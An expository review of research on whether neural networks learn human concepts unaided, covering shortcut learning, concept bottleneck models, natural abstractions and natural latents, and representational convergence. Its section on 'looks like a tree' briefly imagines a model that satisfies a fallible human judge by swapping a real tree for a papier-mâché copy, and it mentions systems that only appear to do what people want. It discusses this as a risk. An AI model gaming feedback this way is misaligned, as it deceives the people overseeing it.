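# Learning human abstractions without specifying them, and the role of modularity

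## What is a human abstraction, and why try not to specify it?

An abstraction, or concept, is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. "Rectangle" keeps the four straight sides and the right angles, and drops size, colour and position. A human abstraction is one that people ordinarily use in thought or language. Machine-learning models also summarise their inputs, but the usual way of building them doesn't ensure that their summaries match the ones people use. Researchers don't yet know whether a model can learn to represent and use human abstractions that nobody has labelled, listed or programmed. The question matters mainly for oversight, because people can more easily check a model's reasoning, and guess what it will do in a new situation, if it works with concepts they share.

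Nicky Pochinkov raised the question in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *What Makes an Idea Understandable? On Architecturally and Culturally Natural Ideas*. The post includes a small experiment with coloured shapes.

### Red rectangles and blue circles

The experiment used a convolutional neural network, a type of image classifier that passes small pattern detectors across a picture. Training such a network means giving it examples with the right answers and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its own answers match. Pochinkov first trained the network to tell rectangles from circles. A second, shorter round of training (fine-tuning) used only red rectangles and blue circles, so that colour and shape always gave the same answer. The test afterwards uses blue rectangles and red circles, which a classifier gets all right if it goes by shape and all wrong if it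 goes by colour.

One version started from white or grey shapes, and the other from shapes in random colours. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing would score about 50.

| First training | Fine-tuning steps | White | Grey | Random colours | Red rectangles, blue circles | Blue rectangles, red circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White or grey shapes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 79.2 | 75.4 | 37.5 |
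| White or grey shapes | 1,000 | 50.7 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Random colours | 0 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Random colours | 250 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Random colours | 500 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 89.9 |
| Random colours | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 74.8 |
| Random colours | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 69.8 |

Before any fine-tuning, the network first trained on white shapes classified white figures perfectly but scored 37.5% on blue rectangles and red circles, so it had learned something closer to "white rectangle" than to "rectangle". After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it scored 0% on those coloured shapes, which means it sorted them by colour every time. Its accuracy on white shapes, where colour gives no help, had fallen to chance.

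Starting from random colours works better at first. Accuracy on the swapped colours begins at 99.6% but drops to 69.8% after 2,000 steps, and is still falling when the table ends. The network still scores 99% or more on white, grey and randomly coloured shapes, so it can still use shape, but colour increasingly overrides shape when the two conflict. Pochinkov calls the experiment brief and reports no repeat runs, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures.

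Neither version shows a network finding a human concept unaided. In the random-colour version, rectangles come in every colour, so the training data show that colour is irrelevant, and someone who already knew that a rectangle can be any colour chose those data. Each training image also came with the label "rectangle" or "circle". This is concept supervision, a training signal that indicates, for each example, whether or how far a given concept applies. Pochinkov concluded that one can force a network to learn a human abstraction in individual cases, and asked for a general way to get "human abstractions instead of alien abstractions" without spelling out each one.

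### Why colour wins

The example goes back to a talk by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Pochinkov explains it by how much machinery a network needs for each rule. An ordinary digital image already stores its colours as separate numbers, so a network needs almost no machinery to read them. To use shape, it has to detect edges, assemble them into outlines and compare the outlines. Both rules fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and the network learns the one that needs less machinery. Inductive bias is the general term for whatever leads a learner to one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. It can come from the network's architecture, the training method or the form of the input. Pochinkov thought it much less clear which rule a network would learn from vector graphics, which describe a picture as a list of shapes rather than a grid of pixels.

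Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested the same idea with more control. They generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and studied the models' representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode each image. They used a probe, a simple classifier that receives only this internal activity and has to name the colour, shape or texture. In two standard architectures, before any training, colour was the easiest for the probe to identify, then shape, then texture. When they trained the networks on images where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the networks came to represent colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers the probe recovered shape less accurately than it had from the untrained network, so training had partly erased a feature that would have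 solved the task.

A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label more accurately. In a second experiment, on strings of binary digits, Hermann and Lampinen found that the network relied more on an easy rule that was right 80% of the time than on a harder rule that was right 90% of the time. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for XOR, a simple pattern that no single weighted sum of the inputs can capture. Earlier work had shown that a two-layer network with standard training can learn XOR in *d* dimensions from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than *d*. The 2026 paper proves that this number is no longer enough when the data also contain an easy, linear correlation with the label.

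A shortcut is a feature that works on the training data but is not the one people intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected examples in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Networks that recognise cows on grass fail on cows at a beach. One pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Larger datasets do not solve the problem, because grazing cows are usually on grass in the real world too.

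Geirhos and colleagues also concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". With the red rectangles, for example, nothing in the fine-tuning images marks shape as the right answer, and a person who saw the same images labelled with two made-up words might well go by colour too. The missing information could come from other data or from the network's design. In a toy example of theirs, a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole image, learned to tell stars from moons by their position. They note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut. A designer who chooses a convolutional network therefore specifies that position does not matter without labelling any examples.

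There is also no obvious part of a network to repair after training. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer. The shortcut was spread through the whole network. Layers near the input contributed to it mostly by encoding the unwanted feature, and deeper layers by losing the intended one.

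### Writing the concepts down

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which concepts to use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave this approach its standard form. Each training example has an input *x* (such as a photograph of a bird), a list of concept values *c* (such as "black wing: yes"), and a final answer *y* (such as the species). One part of the model, *g*, predicts the concepts from the input, and another part, *f*, predicts the answer from those concept values alone, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). A user can therefore overwrite a concept value that looks wrong and see how the answer changes.

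The bottleneck models, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, graded arthritis on knee X-rays slightly better than an ordinary network did. Correcting two concept values by hand cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes, the best bottleneck model did slightly worse than the ordinary network, misidentifying 19.9% of birds compared with 17.5%.

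The bottleneck also gave partial protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% wrong, and the best bottleneck models got 48.2% wrong. The background is a poor guide to a concept like "black wing", because black wings occur in many species and therefore against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

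Explicit specification works, up to a point, where experts already have a list, like those ten clinical variables that radiologists use to assign the grade. Most human concepts are harder to specify. There are a great many of them, and somebody has to annotate each one on every training example. Many have vague boundaries. Even for bird attributes, the annotations were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. And often nobody knows the full list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes incomplete lists as typical of real datasets. For example, a list for classifying animals might leave out "scales", and the model then has trouble with reptiles. Automatic methods for generating the list need a large pretrained model that works well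 in the domain. They also need concepts that people can put into words, so they leave out anything people recognise but can't describe.

Even when a concept is on the list, the model may detect something else under that name. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) counts this problem, called concept leakage, among the main weaknesses of the approach. The concept values carry extra information that is unrelated to the concept but helps with the answer. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) gives a clear example from a system that detects pain in sheep from their faces. The system labelled six of eleven noses in the test images "extended-V" although annotators had marked them "shallow-U", and it then used the wrong label as evidence that the animal was free of pain. The paper attributes these errors to the small number of severe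 nose states in the data. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) notes that bottleneck models score much better than chance even when their concepts are random words, and that there is no systematic way to check whether a model has learned its concepts as intended.

*In Defense of Information Leakage* argues instead that designers should allow leakage and make use of it, because a model with an incomplete list of concepts can only be accurate if some extra information gets through. That may well be right for accuracy, but it gives up part of the reason for naming the concepts, since a user can no longer assume that the value under "wing colour" reflects only wing colour.

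### Medium-length sleeves

Pochinkov's second example is sleeve length, a concept that few people would think to put on a list. The model was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It had about a million parameters and learned from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. It compressed each picture to two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a map. From points in some regions of the map the network generates T-shirts, and from points in others it generates long-sleeved tops.

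A person asked to draw something halfway between a long-sleeved shirt and a T-shirt would probably draw a shirt with sleeves to the elbow. When the autoencoder goes from long sleeves to short ones, the long sleeves merge into the body of the garment while separate short sleeves grow out of it. Pochinkov also describes this as the model laying a picture of a T-shirt over a picture of a long-sleeved one. The training images contained no medium-length sleeves, but people don't see many either, and they have no trouble drawing them. People treat sleeve length as one quantity that can take any value, whereas the network had two separate patterns and blended them.

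Pochinkov expected larger models trained on more data to come closer to the human concept, and tested the 2022 versions of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Both mostly drew short or long sleeves instead of the medium sleeves requested. A few pictures were about right. Others showed long sleeves rolled up, or both kinds of sleeve on one shirt, much like the small autoencoder's output. The successes are hard to interpret because the generators' training data may have included medium sleeves, in which case the pictures reflect memorization rather than a grasp of length. This is thin evidence about scale, and it comes from old systems.

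### Containing, locating and relying on a concept

People often confuse three claims about a model and a concept. The first is that the model *contains* the concept, meaning its internal activity carries the information needed to apply it. The second is that researchers can *locate* the concept, meaning they can identify where and how the activity encodes it. The third is that the model *relies on* the concept, meaning its answers depend on it and continue to do so in new situations.

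Probes are the usual way to locate a concept, but both success and failure need careful interpretation. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), a paper about brain recordings, explains that when a linear probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that a later stage could read directly. When the probe fails, the information may still be present in a more complicated form. Success also doesn't show that a network learned the concept, since Hermann and Lampinen's probe decoded colour perfectly from untrained networks.

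A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. Koh and colleagues raise this objection to searching for concepts in a trained network. Even if a probe detects that the network encodes a narrow joint space, it is hard to test whether this affects the grade. (Their probes were also less accurate than the bottleneck, with 9% error on bird attributes compared with 3%.) Similarly, anyone can mark the regions of the clothing model's map that hold short and long sleeves, but moving from one to the other does not lengthen a sleeve.

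Testing whether a network relies on a feature requires an intervention. Hermann and Lampinen made one feature uninformative at test time and measured how well the network did using the other. Pochinkov's test is harsher because swapping the colours sets the two features against each other. After 2,000 steps, the network that began with random colours relied less on shape, but it clearly still contained the shape distinction, because it sorted randomly coloured figures almost without error. The network that began with white shapes is harder to judge. Pochinkov writes that it completely forgets about shapes, but the scores show only that its answers no longer depended on shape. Finding out whether it still contained the distinction would require looking inside it. Hermann and Lampinen could often partly recover features that a network wasn't using, though in their binary-digit experiment they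 could reliably recover the harder feature only when the network was using it.

### Natural to a culture, natural to an architecture

Some human abstractions vary between cultures. *What Makes an Idea Understandable?* separates two reasons why an idea may come easily to people. It can be *culturally natural*, meaning easy because of a person's surroundings and what they have already learned, or *architecturally natural*, meaning easy because of how the human brain works. When asked to place the number 10 on a line from 1 to 100, people generally put it about a tenth of the way along, but in tests that the writer Alex Bellos describes, members of some tribal societies put it much closer to the middle. Schooling may be a large part of why an evenly spaced number line can feel like common sense. Colour categories differ too, and those of the Himba people give more weight to brightness than those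 of English speakers.

Networks have architectures too, and colour is natural to an image classifier much as some ideas are natural to a brain. But what is natural to a network may not be natural to a brain. Pochinkov also looked for a mismatch in the other direction, a pattern that a network learns easily but people cannot see, by training small networks to distinguish between the outputs of two random-number generators. The networks did not learn to do it, so the "alien abstraction" remained hypothetical.

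The two kinds of naturalness call for different approaches. A model has to learn a culture-specific concept from data from that culture, however well its architecture suits human thought. Choosing the culture therefore means choosing whose concepts the model learns, and Pochinkov acknowledges the drawback that such a model would probably take on the values of particular people rather than everyone's. There is more hope that models will learn concepts that do not depend on culture, especially if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and many different kinds of learner arrive at the same ones.

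Pochinkov's only suggestion for a general method was that research into modularity, the division of a network into parts with distinct jobs, might reveal which conditions lead a network to human-like concepts by default. The post presents this as an intuition and does not test it. In the coloured shapes example, the method would have to get a network that had learned to recognise rectangles to reuse the same machinery for red rectangles, instead of building a colour detector from scratch. Training on white shapes first was an attempt to get this kind of reuse, and it failed.

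## Should different learners be expected to share concepts?

One reason to expect different learners to share concepts is that the world itself may favour some summaries over others. This idea underlies the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. He describes an abstraction as keeping the information about one part of the world that matters far away, in other places or at later times. He proposes that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

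A gas in a box is the usual example. Its molecules have far more positions and speeds than anyone could record, but collisions scramble these details so quickly that they don't help predict how the gas will affect anything outside the box. For most purposes, the temperature, pressure and volume are enough.

The hypothesis has three parts. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. Both are empirical, and researchers could test them by simulating a system, computing which information matters at a distance, and comparing the result with human concepts. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries. This part is more mathematical,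 because theorems might establish which learners will acquire which abstractions. Experiments would have to cover the cases the theorems miss. Convergence could hold without human-compatibility, in which case machines would share summaries with one another but not with people.

Few people work on this. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers do.

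### Two agents with the same predictions

Two models can make identical predictions but work quite differently inside, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's concepts must still translate into the other's.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, hold probabilities about the world and update them on evidence. Both observe two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be the states of two distant regions of a gas. They assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, but they may explain what they see with different latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variable, *B*, determines hers, *A*, whichever latent variable Bob uses.

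The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable *L* satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have to do with each other:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*)

Once someone knows *L*, seeing *X*₁ does not help them predict *X*₂. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls in this way. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation, since latent variables are usually meant to explain such connections.

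*Redundancy* means that each observation is enough by itself to work out *L*, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

*L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it to the extent that the colour can be determined from any one patch. A *natural latent* is redundant in this way, and the parts are also independent of each other once its value is known. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for distant regions of a gas at equilibrium, because every region has the same temperature and their molecular details are otherwise unrelated.

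The main theorem is that Alice gets her guarantee if and only if *A* is a natural latent. The "if" half has a short proof. If *A* is redundant, it equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂). By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given any value of *B*, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. *A* is then independent of itself given *B*, which is possible only if *A* is constant for each value of *B*.

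For the "only if" half, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for its own connection with the other. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so *X*₁ alone must determine *A*, and so must *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that if both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the two are the same concept under different names.

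Real cases rarely meet either condition exactly, but small violations cause only small losses in translation. Wentworth and Lorell measure error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The redundancy error *r* is the uncertainty about *A* that remains after seeing only one of the observations. The mediation error *m* measures how far the actual probabilities are from ones that satisfy Bob's mediation condition exactly. With two observations, someone who knows *B* has at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty left about *A*.

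### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Suppose a coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 2,000 times. *X*₁ is the first 1,000 flips and *X*₂ is the second 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell compare two latent variables, the bias and the median of *X*₁, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often in those flips.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because anyone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The majority result satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the first batch determines it but someone who has seen only the second has to guess. After 700 heads in the second batch, the guess is almost certainly right, but after 510 there is still roughly a one-in-three chance that the first batch had a majority of tails. Averaged over all outcomes, the remaining uncertainty is 0.058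 bits. A rough estimate gives a similar figure, because the majority is seriously in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit.

With *m* = 0 and *r* = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result. An agent that describes the coin by its bias can therefore translate "mostly heads" with almost no loss.

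The majority result can't be translated back into the bias, because "mostly heads" covers every bias above one half. It also doesn't mediate between the batches. First batches with 950 heads and 550 heads both count as mostly heads, but they lead to very different expectations about the second batch. The bias is closer to a natural latent because both batches give nearly the same estimate of it. But 1,000 flips determine it only to within a few percentage points, so its later decimal places are not redundant. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either batch, but leaves a little of the connection between the batches unexplained.

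### From the theorem to trained models

The theorem assumes that the agents already make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and Pochinkov's coloured shapes show how limiting this assumption is. For the red rectangles and blue circles, let *X*₁ be a figure's colour and *X*₂ its shape. Each determines the other, so the distinction between the two kinds of figure is an exact natural latent, and "red" translates perfectly into "rectangle". An agent that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape satisfy every condition of the theorem on these images, but they disagree about a blue rectangle. The guarantee covers only situations where the agents' predictions agree, and shortcuts cause problems in situations where they don't.

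The theorem also doesn't show that human concepts are natural latents. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, for instance, but there is no informative quantity that a person could determine with certainty from the father's height alone and also from the son's alone, so nothing satisfies redundancy and also explains the correlation. Wentworth and Lorell's examples come from gases, dice and random processes. Whether "tree" or "promise" is a natural latent, as temperature is for a gas, is an empirical question.

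Where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners will tend to use them. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the observations, which suits a system that can pass only limited information from one stage to the next. It is also the largest summary that every observation contains, which suits a system that must cope with losing some of its inputs. Both points are plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover training, so it can't predict what a particular network will learn from a given amount of data.

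Another gap concerns how a model encodes what it knows. If *B* determines *A*, a translation from *B* to *A* exists, but computing it may take any amount of work. Cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when the output contains all the information in the input. A network could similarly contain a human concept without anyone being able to locate it. Wentworth conceded this point about earlier versions of the theory, and the 2025 theorem also concerns only amounts of information.

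Alice and Bob must also divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, both left or both right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. Physicists could instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the displacement from one particle to the other. Then only the midpoint reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Re-describing each particle separately leaves both conditions intact. Wentworth answers that physical influence is local, which makes some divisions much more reasonable than others. That seems a good answer for regions of space, although descriptions that mix distant parts, like the midpoint, are common in physics. It is less obvious what counts as local in a body of text.

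### Learners with different goals

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is mainly because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept of one. Limited memory and goals also affect which abstractions a system forms, and the post illustrates the effect of goals with an imaginary game.

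The game is played on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. An agent can move a cursor around the grid and flip the pixel underneath it, and it scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. One perfect program would list the right action for every pixel separately. A shorter one would sort the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half", so a training process that favours short programs would favour this abstraction. If the grid stayed the same but the agent scored instead for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the central four-by-four square, a short program would use "edge" and "centre" instead of the two halves.

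The post's real-life example is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where to find nectar. People can understand the dance, but only after years of deliberate study. If the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems share abstractions.

Wentworth replied in the comments that systems need similar surroundings to share concepts, but not similar goals or constraints. They don't need similar senses if they are capable enough, since people now use the concepts of infrared and radio waves without being able to see either. Wentworth says that the hypothesis would be clearly refuted if systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge, provided that the goals reward general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire them. Narrower or weaker systems would use different subsets of one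 fixed set of abstractions.

On this reading the hypothesis doesn't cover the pixel game, or a small classifier that only has to separate two groups of pictures. It also becomes harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a system with strange concepts wasn't general enough. The claim about a fixed set is easier to test. Wentworth expects the natural abstractions to be discrete, so a system may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but won't have one of a continuous range of concepts that are almost "tree". Finding capable systems spread along such a range would count against the hypothesis.

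Another commenter pointed out that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. This is relevant to models trained on human text and pictures, because their training data is full of people acting on human concepts.

### "Looks like a tree" and "is a tree"

A model trained to predict people may learn something slightly different from what they mean. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a forum post that was online by March 2023, starts from the fact that people use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and that a good enough fake can fool it. Training a model to predict what people say and do strongly encourages it to learn this procedure, including its mistakes. The training does much less to teach it which things really are trees, because people react to a convincing fake just as they react to a tree.

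"Really a tree" is also hard to define. The post discusses defining it as the verdict people would reach if they kept refining their concept in ways they endorse, for example by studying biology, but that process might never settle or might settle on something else. Asking the model in plain English doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to work out which of the two concepts the words refer to.

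In the post's optimistic case, the concept "really a tree" is also useful in the model's own best account of the world, or easy to derive from it. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this. Real trees have roots and drop seeds, and papier-mâché ones don't, so the distinction helps a model that has to predict such things. How much training rewards learning the distinction therefore depends on whether the data record what happens to trees as well as what people call them. Much of the post's remaining hope rests on this case, but the post predicts that the concepts of more capable models will diverge further from human ones.

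One commenter suggested that the fallible concept might be good enough in a system that is honest, accepts correction and doesn't optimise too hard. The post's author found this plausible, and was mainly concerned with systems far more capable than people. Another commenter expected a model to learn the real concept if a person rewarded it for acting in the world, for instance by cutting down trees. The author replied that the reward still depends on the same fallible judgement, so a model could cut down a tree, replace it with a papier-mâché copy and satisfy a person who wanted the tree left standing.

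### Learning values and pointing to them

Even if a model learns the intended concept, people still have to find it. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*, a post online by August 2020, illustrates this with a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the information about trees, but no variable in it stands for a tree. Using the concept would require a rule, which the post calls an embedding, for picking trees out of the molecules. In this sense, the hard part is pointing to the concept, since any model that predicts the forest well enough has already learned it.

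Neural networks often represent trees more simply than the simulation does. In many of them, a single unit or a simple combination of a few activates in response to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because a network can't pass along every molecular detail, so it relies on compact summaries, and "tree" is a natural one.

Wentworth's post also considers whether the same could happen with human values. Wentworth's rough guess is a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. The next step is to train a second system, with access to the first, on examples or feedback about what people want. With luck, the second system would score well by using the first's model of human values. Wentworth gives this step a 10–20% chance if the simple embedding exists, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps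 half that in the long term.

The second step is the weak one because feedback is only a stand-in for what people want. It has to be good enough to make the model of human values useful to the system, but too noisy for the system to work out how people produce the feedback and predict that directly. Wentworth says that feedback meeting both conditions may not exist. The failure he most expects is a system that only appears to do what people want, which is the tree problem applied to human values.

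In later comments, Wentworth distinguished the things people value from the values themselves, which many readers had failed to do. Wentworth thinks the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are probably natural abstractions, but is much less confident about the values, which vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does. One commenter doubted that the ordinary phrase "human values" refers to anything coherent enough to aim at. The hypothesis is therefore weakest for some of the concepts that AI safety researchers most want models to share.

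### Convergence as in evolution

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, keeps the prediction that learners will often agree but explains it differently. It compares shared concepts to the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. That shape also depended on both animals having a backbone. Squid have no backbone, and they became successful ocean predators with quite different bodies. Similarly, learners may converge on a concept because they face similar data and pressures, and may stop agreeing when the architecture or training changes.

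Some of these pressures are close to universal. Computation uses energy, so any learner benefits from compressing what it knows. An exact description of an apple would need around 10²⁵ numbers, but treating the apple as one object with a position and a momentum is often enough. According to the post, even aliens would probably have arithmetic and some notion of a physical object, but they would probably share "money" or "promise" only if they studied people or learned from human data.

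The main evidence for shared concepts comes from work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier and a person agree about photographs of apples, but adding noise that people can barely see can make the classifier report a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required the answers to be consistent across them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could also recognise. When an image of an elephant was altered until the classifier reported a dinosaur, for example, the animal gained green skin and spikes. The classifiers learned this human-like concept from ordinary photographs, but only with a resolution constraint that the designers had chosen, so part of the information about human concepts came from the design.

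On this view, natural latents explain convergence only where the world provides a stable summary. They don't determine which abstractions a given learner will use, or how well its agreement with people will hold up under strong optimisation. The post's main concern is the concept of goodness. A model and a person could agree about it in every ordinary case but disagree once a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest.

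One commenter objected that the two hypotheses are hard to tell apart. They argued that nearly every learner is under pressure to predict well and save resources, and that concepts arising from these pressures alone would be fully natural. The objection holds for arithmetic, and probably for solid objects. The disagreement is about concepts that also need, for example, a particular architecture or a human upbringing. We can't identify those concepts from agreement among similar learners, so a useful test has to vary the learners' architectures, data and goals, and check which concepts they still share.

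## Do trained models converge on one another and on people?

Few experiments vary a learner's architecture, data and goals. Most researchers have instead compared large collections of existing models that differ in these ways. They measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar. Two models can align closely with each other but poorly with a person, so agreement among models and agreement with people need separate evidence.

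### Comparing two representations

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer. Researchers can't compare lists from two networks number by number, because the networks' units don't correspond and the lists may differ in length. Instead, they give both networks the same items and compare which items get similar lists in each. They can even compare a vision model with a language model by giving the first photographs and the second their captions.

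*Neighbour overlap* is the average share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours in model A that are also among its *k* nearest neighbours in model B:

overlap = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

Here *n* is the number of items, and *N*ᴬ(*i*) is the set of *k* items that model A places closest to item *i*.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between items, including how strong each similarity is:

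CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

*X* and *Y* hold the two models' lists, with one row per item and each column shifted to average zero. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both scores range from 0 to 1. CKA reaches 1 only if the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall size.

Neighbour overlap is a less strict measure of similarity than CKA. Suppose two models put the distances between items in the same order, but one stretches the large distances far more than the small ones. Every item has the same neighbours in both models, so the overlap is 1, but CKA can be lower.

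Some similarity measures count any two models as matching. For example, a measure that ignores every reversible linear change generally can't distinguish two networks if both layers have at least as many units as there are items. If a measure required exact distances to match, almost no pair of differently built models would qualify. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't judge whether models converge without specifying what to compare and which differences to ignore.

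### The Platonic hypothesis and a correction for chance

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola gave the question its current form in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposed that networks trained with different goals, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The proposal resembles the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it started from measurements of trained networks.

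Huh and colleagues' best-known result is that more capable language models had higher neighbour overlap with vision models, up to about 0.16. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but most of an item's neighbours still differ between the two models. They left open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment. They also reported only a very weak trend for CKA, a discrepancy that *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) lists among the puzzles about the hypothesis.

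Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. First, wider models can get higher similarity scores by chance. The CKA between two sets of pure noise is above zero, and it grows with the number of units relative to the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which means 1,024 pairs for two 32-layer models, and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to have a close match by luck.

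Their correction estimates what chance alone would produce. They shuffle the captions so that each photograph goes with a random one, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they take a threshold *τ* that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score *s*:

calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if this is negative

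A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA showed no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The same pattern appeared with videos instead of photographs if the video model was large enough.

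Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, because models that arrange items the same way overall must also agree on each item's neighbours, but models can agree on the neighbours and still arrange the items differently on a large scale.

### Which structure do models share?

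Two papers from autumn 2026 dispute how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that moving from neighbour overlap to CKA changes two things at once. CKA covers large distances as well as small ones, and it uses exact distances, whereas neighbour overlap uses only which points are neighbours.

To separate these, You and colleagues built a large-scale measure that ignores exact distances. For each model they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links with the smallest total length that joins all *n* items into one network. They then counted the links that two models' trees shared. On the same kind of test with 204 model pairs, this overlap also rose with capability after calibration. They concluded that models converge globally as well as locally on which items are related.

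They next gave each shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement removed about 60% of a link's credit, 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score remained. When a 1% disagreement removed about as much, less than 6% of either score remained. The rise in scores with capability also flattened, so better models were not steadily approaching the same distances. This is more informative than the drop in scores, since a stricter test inevitably lowers them.

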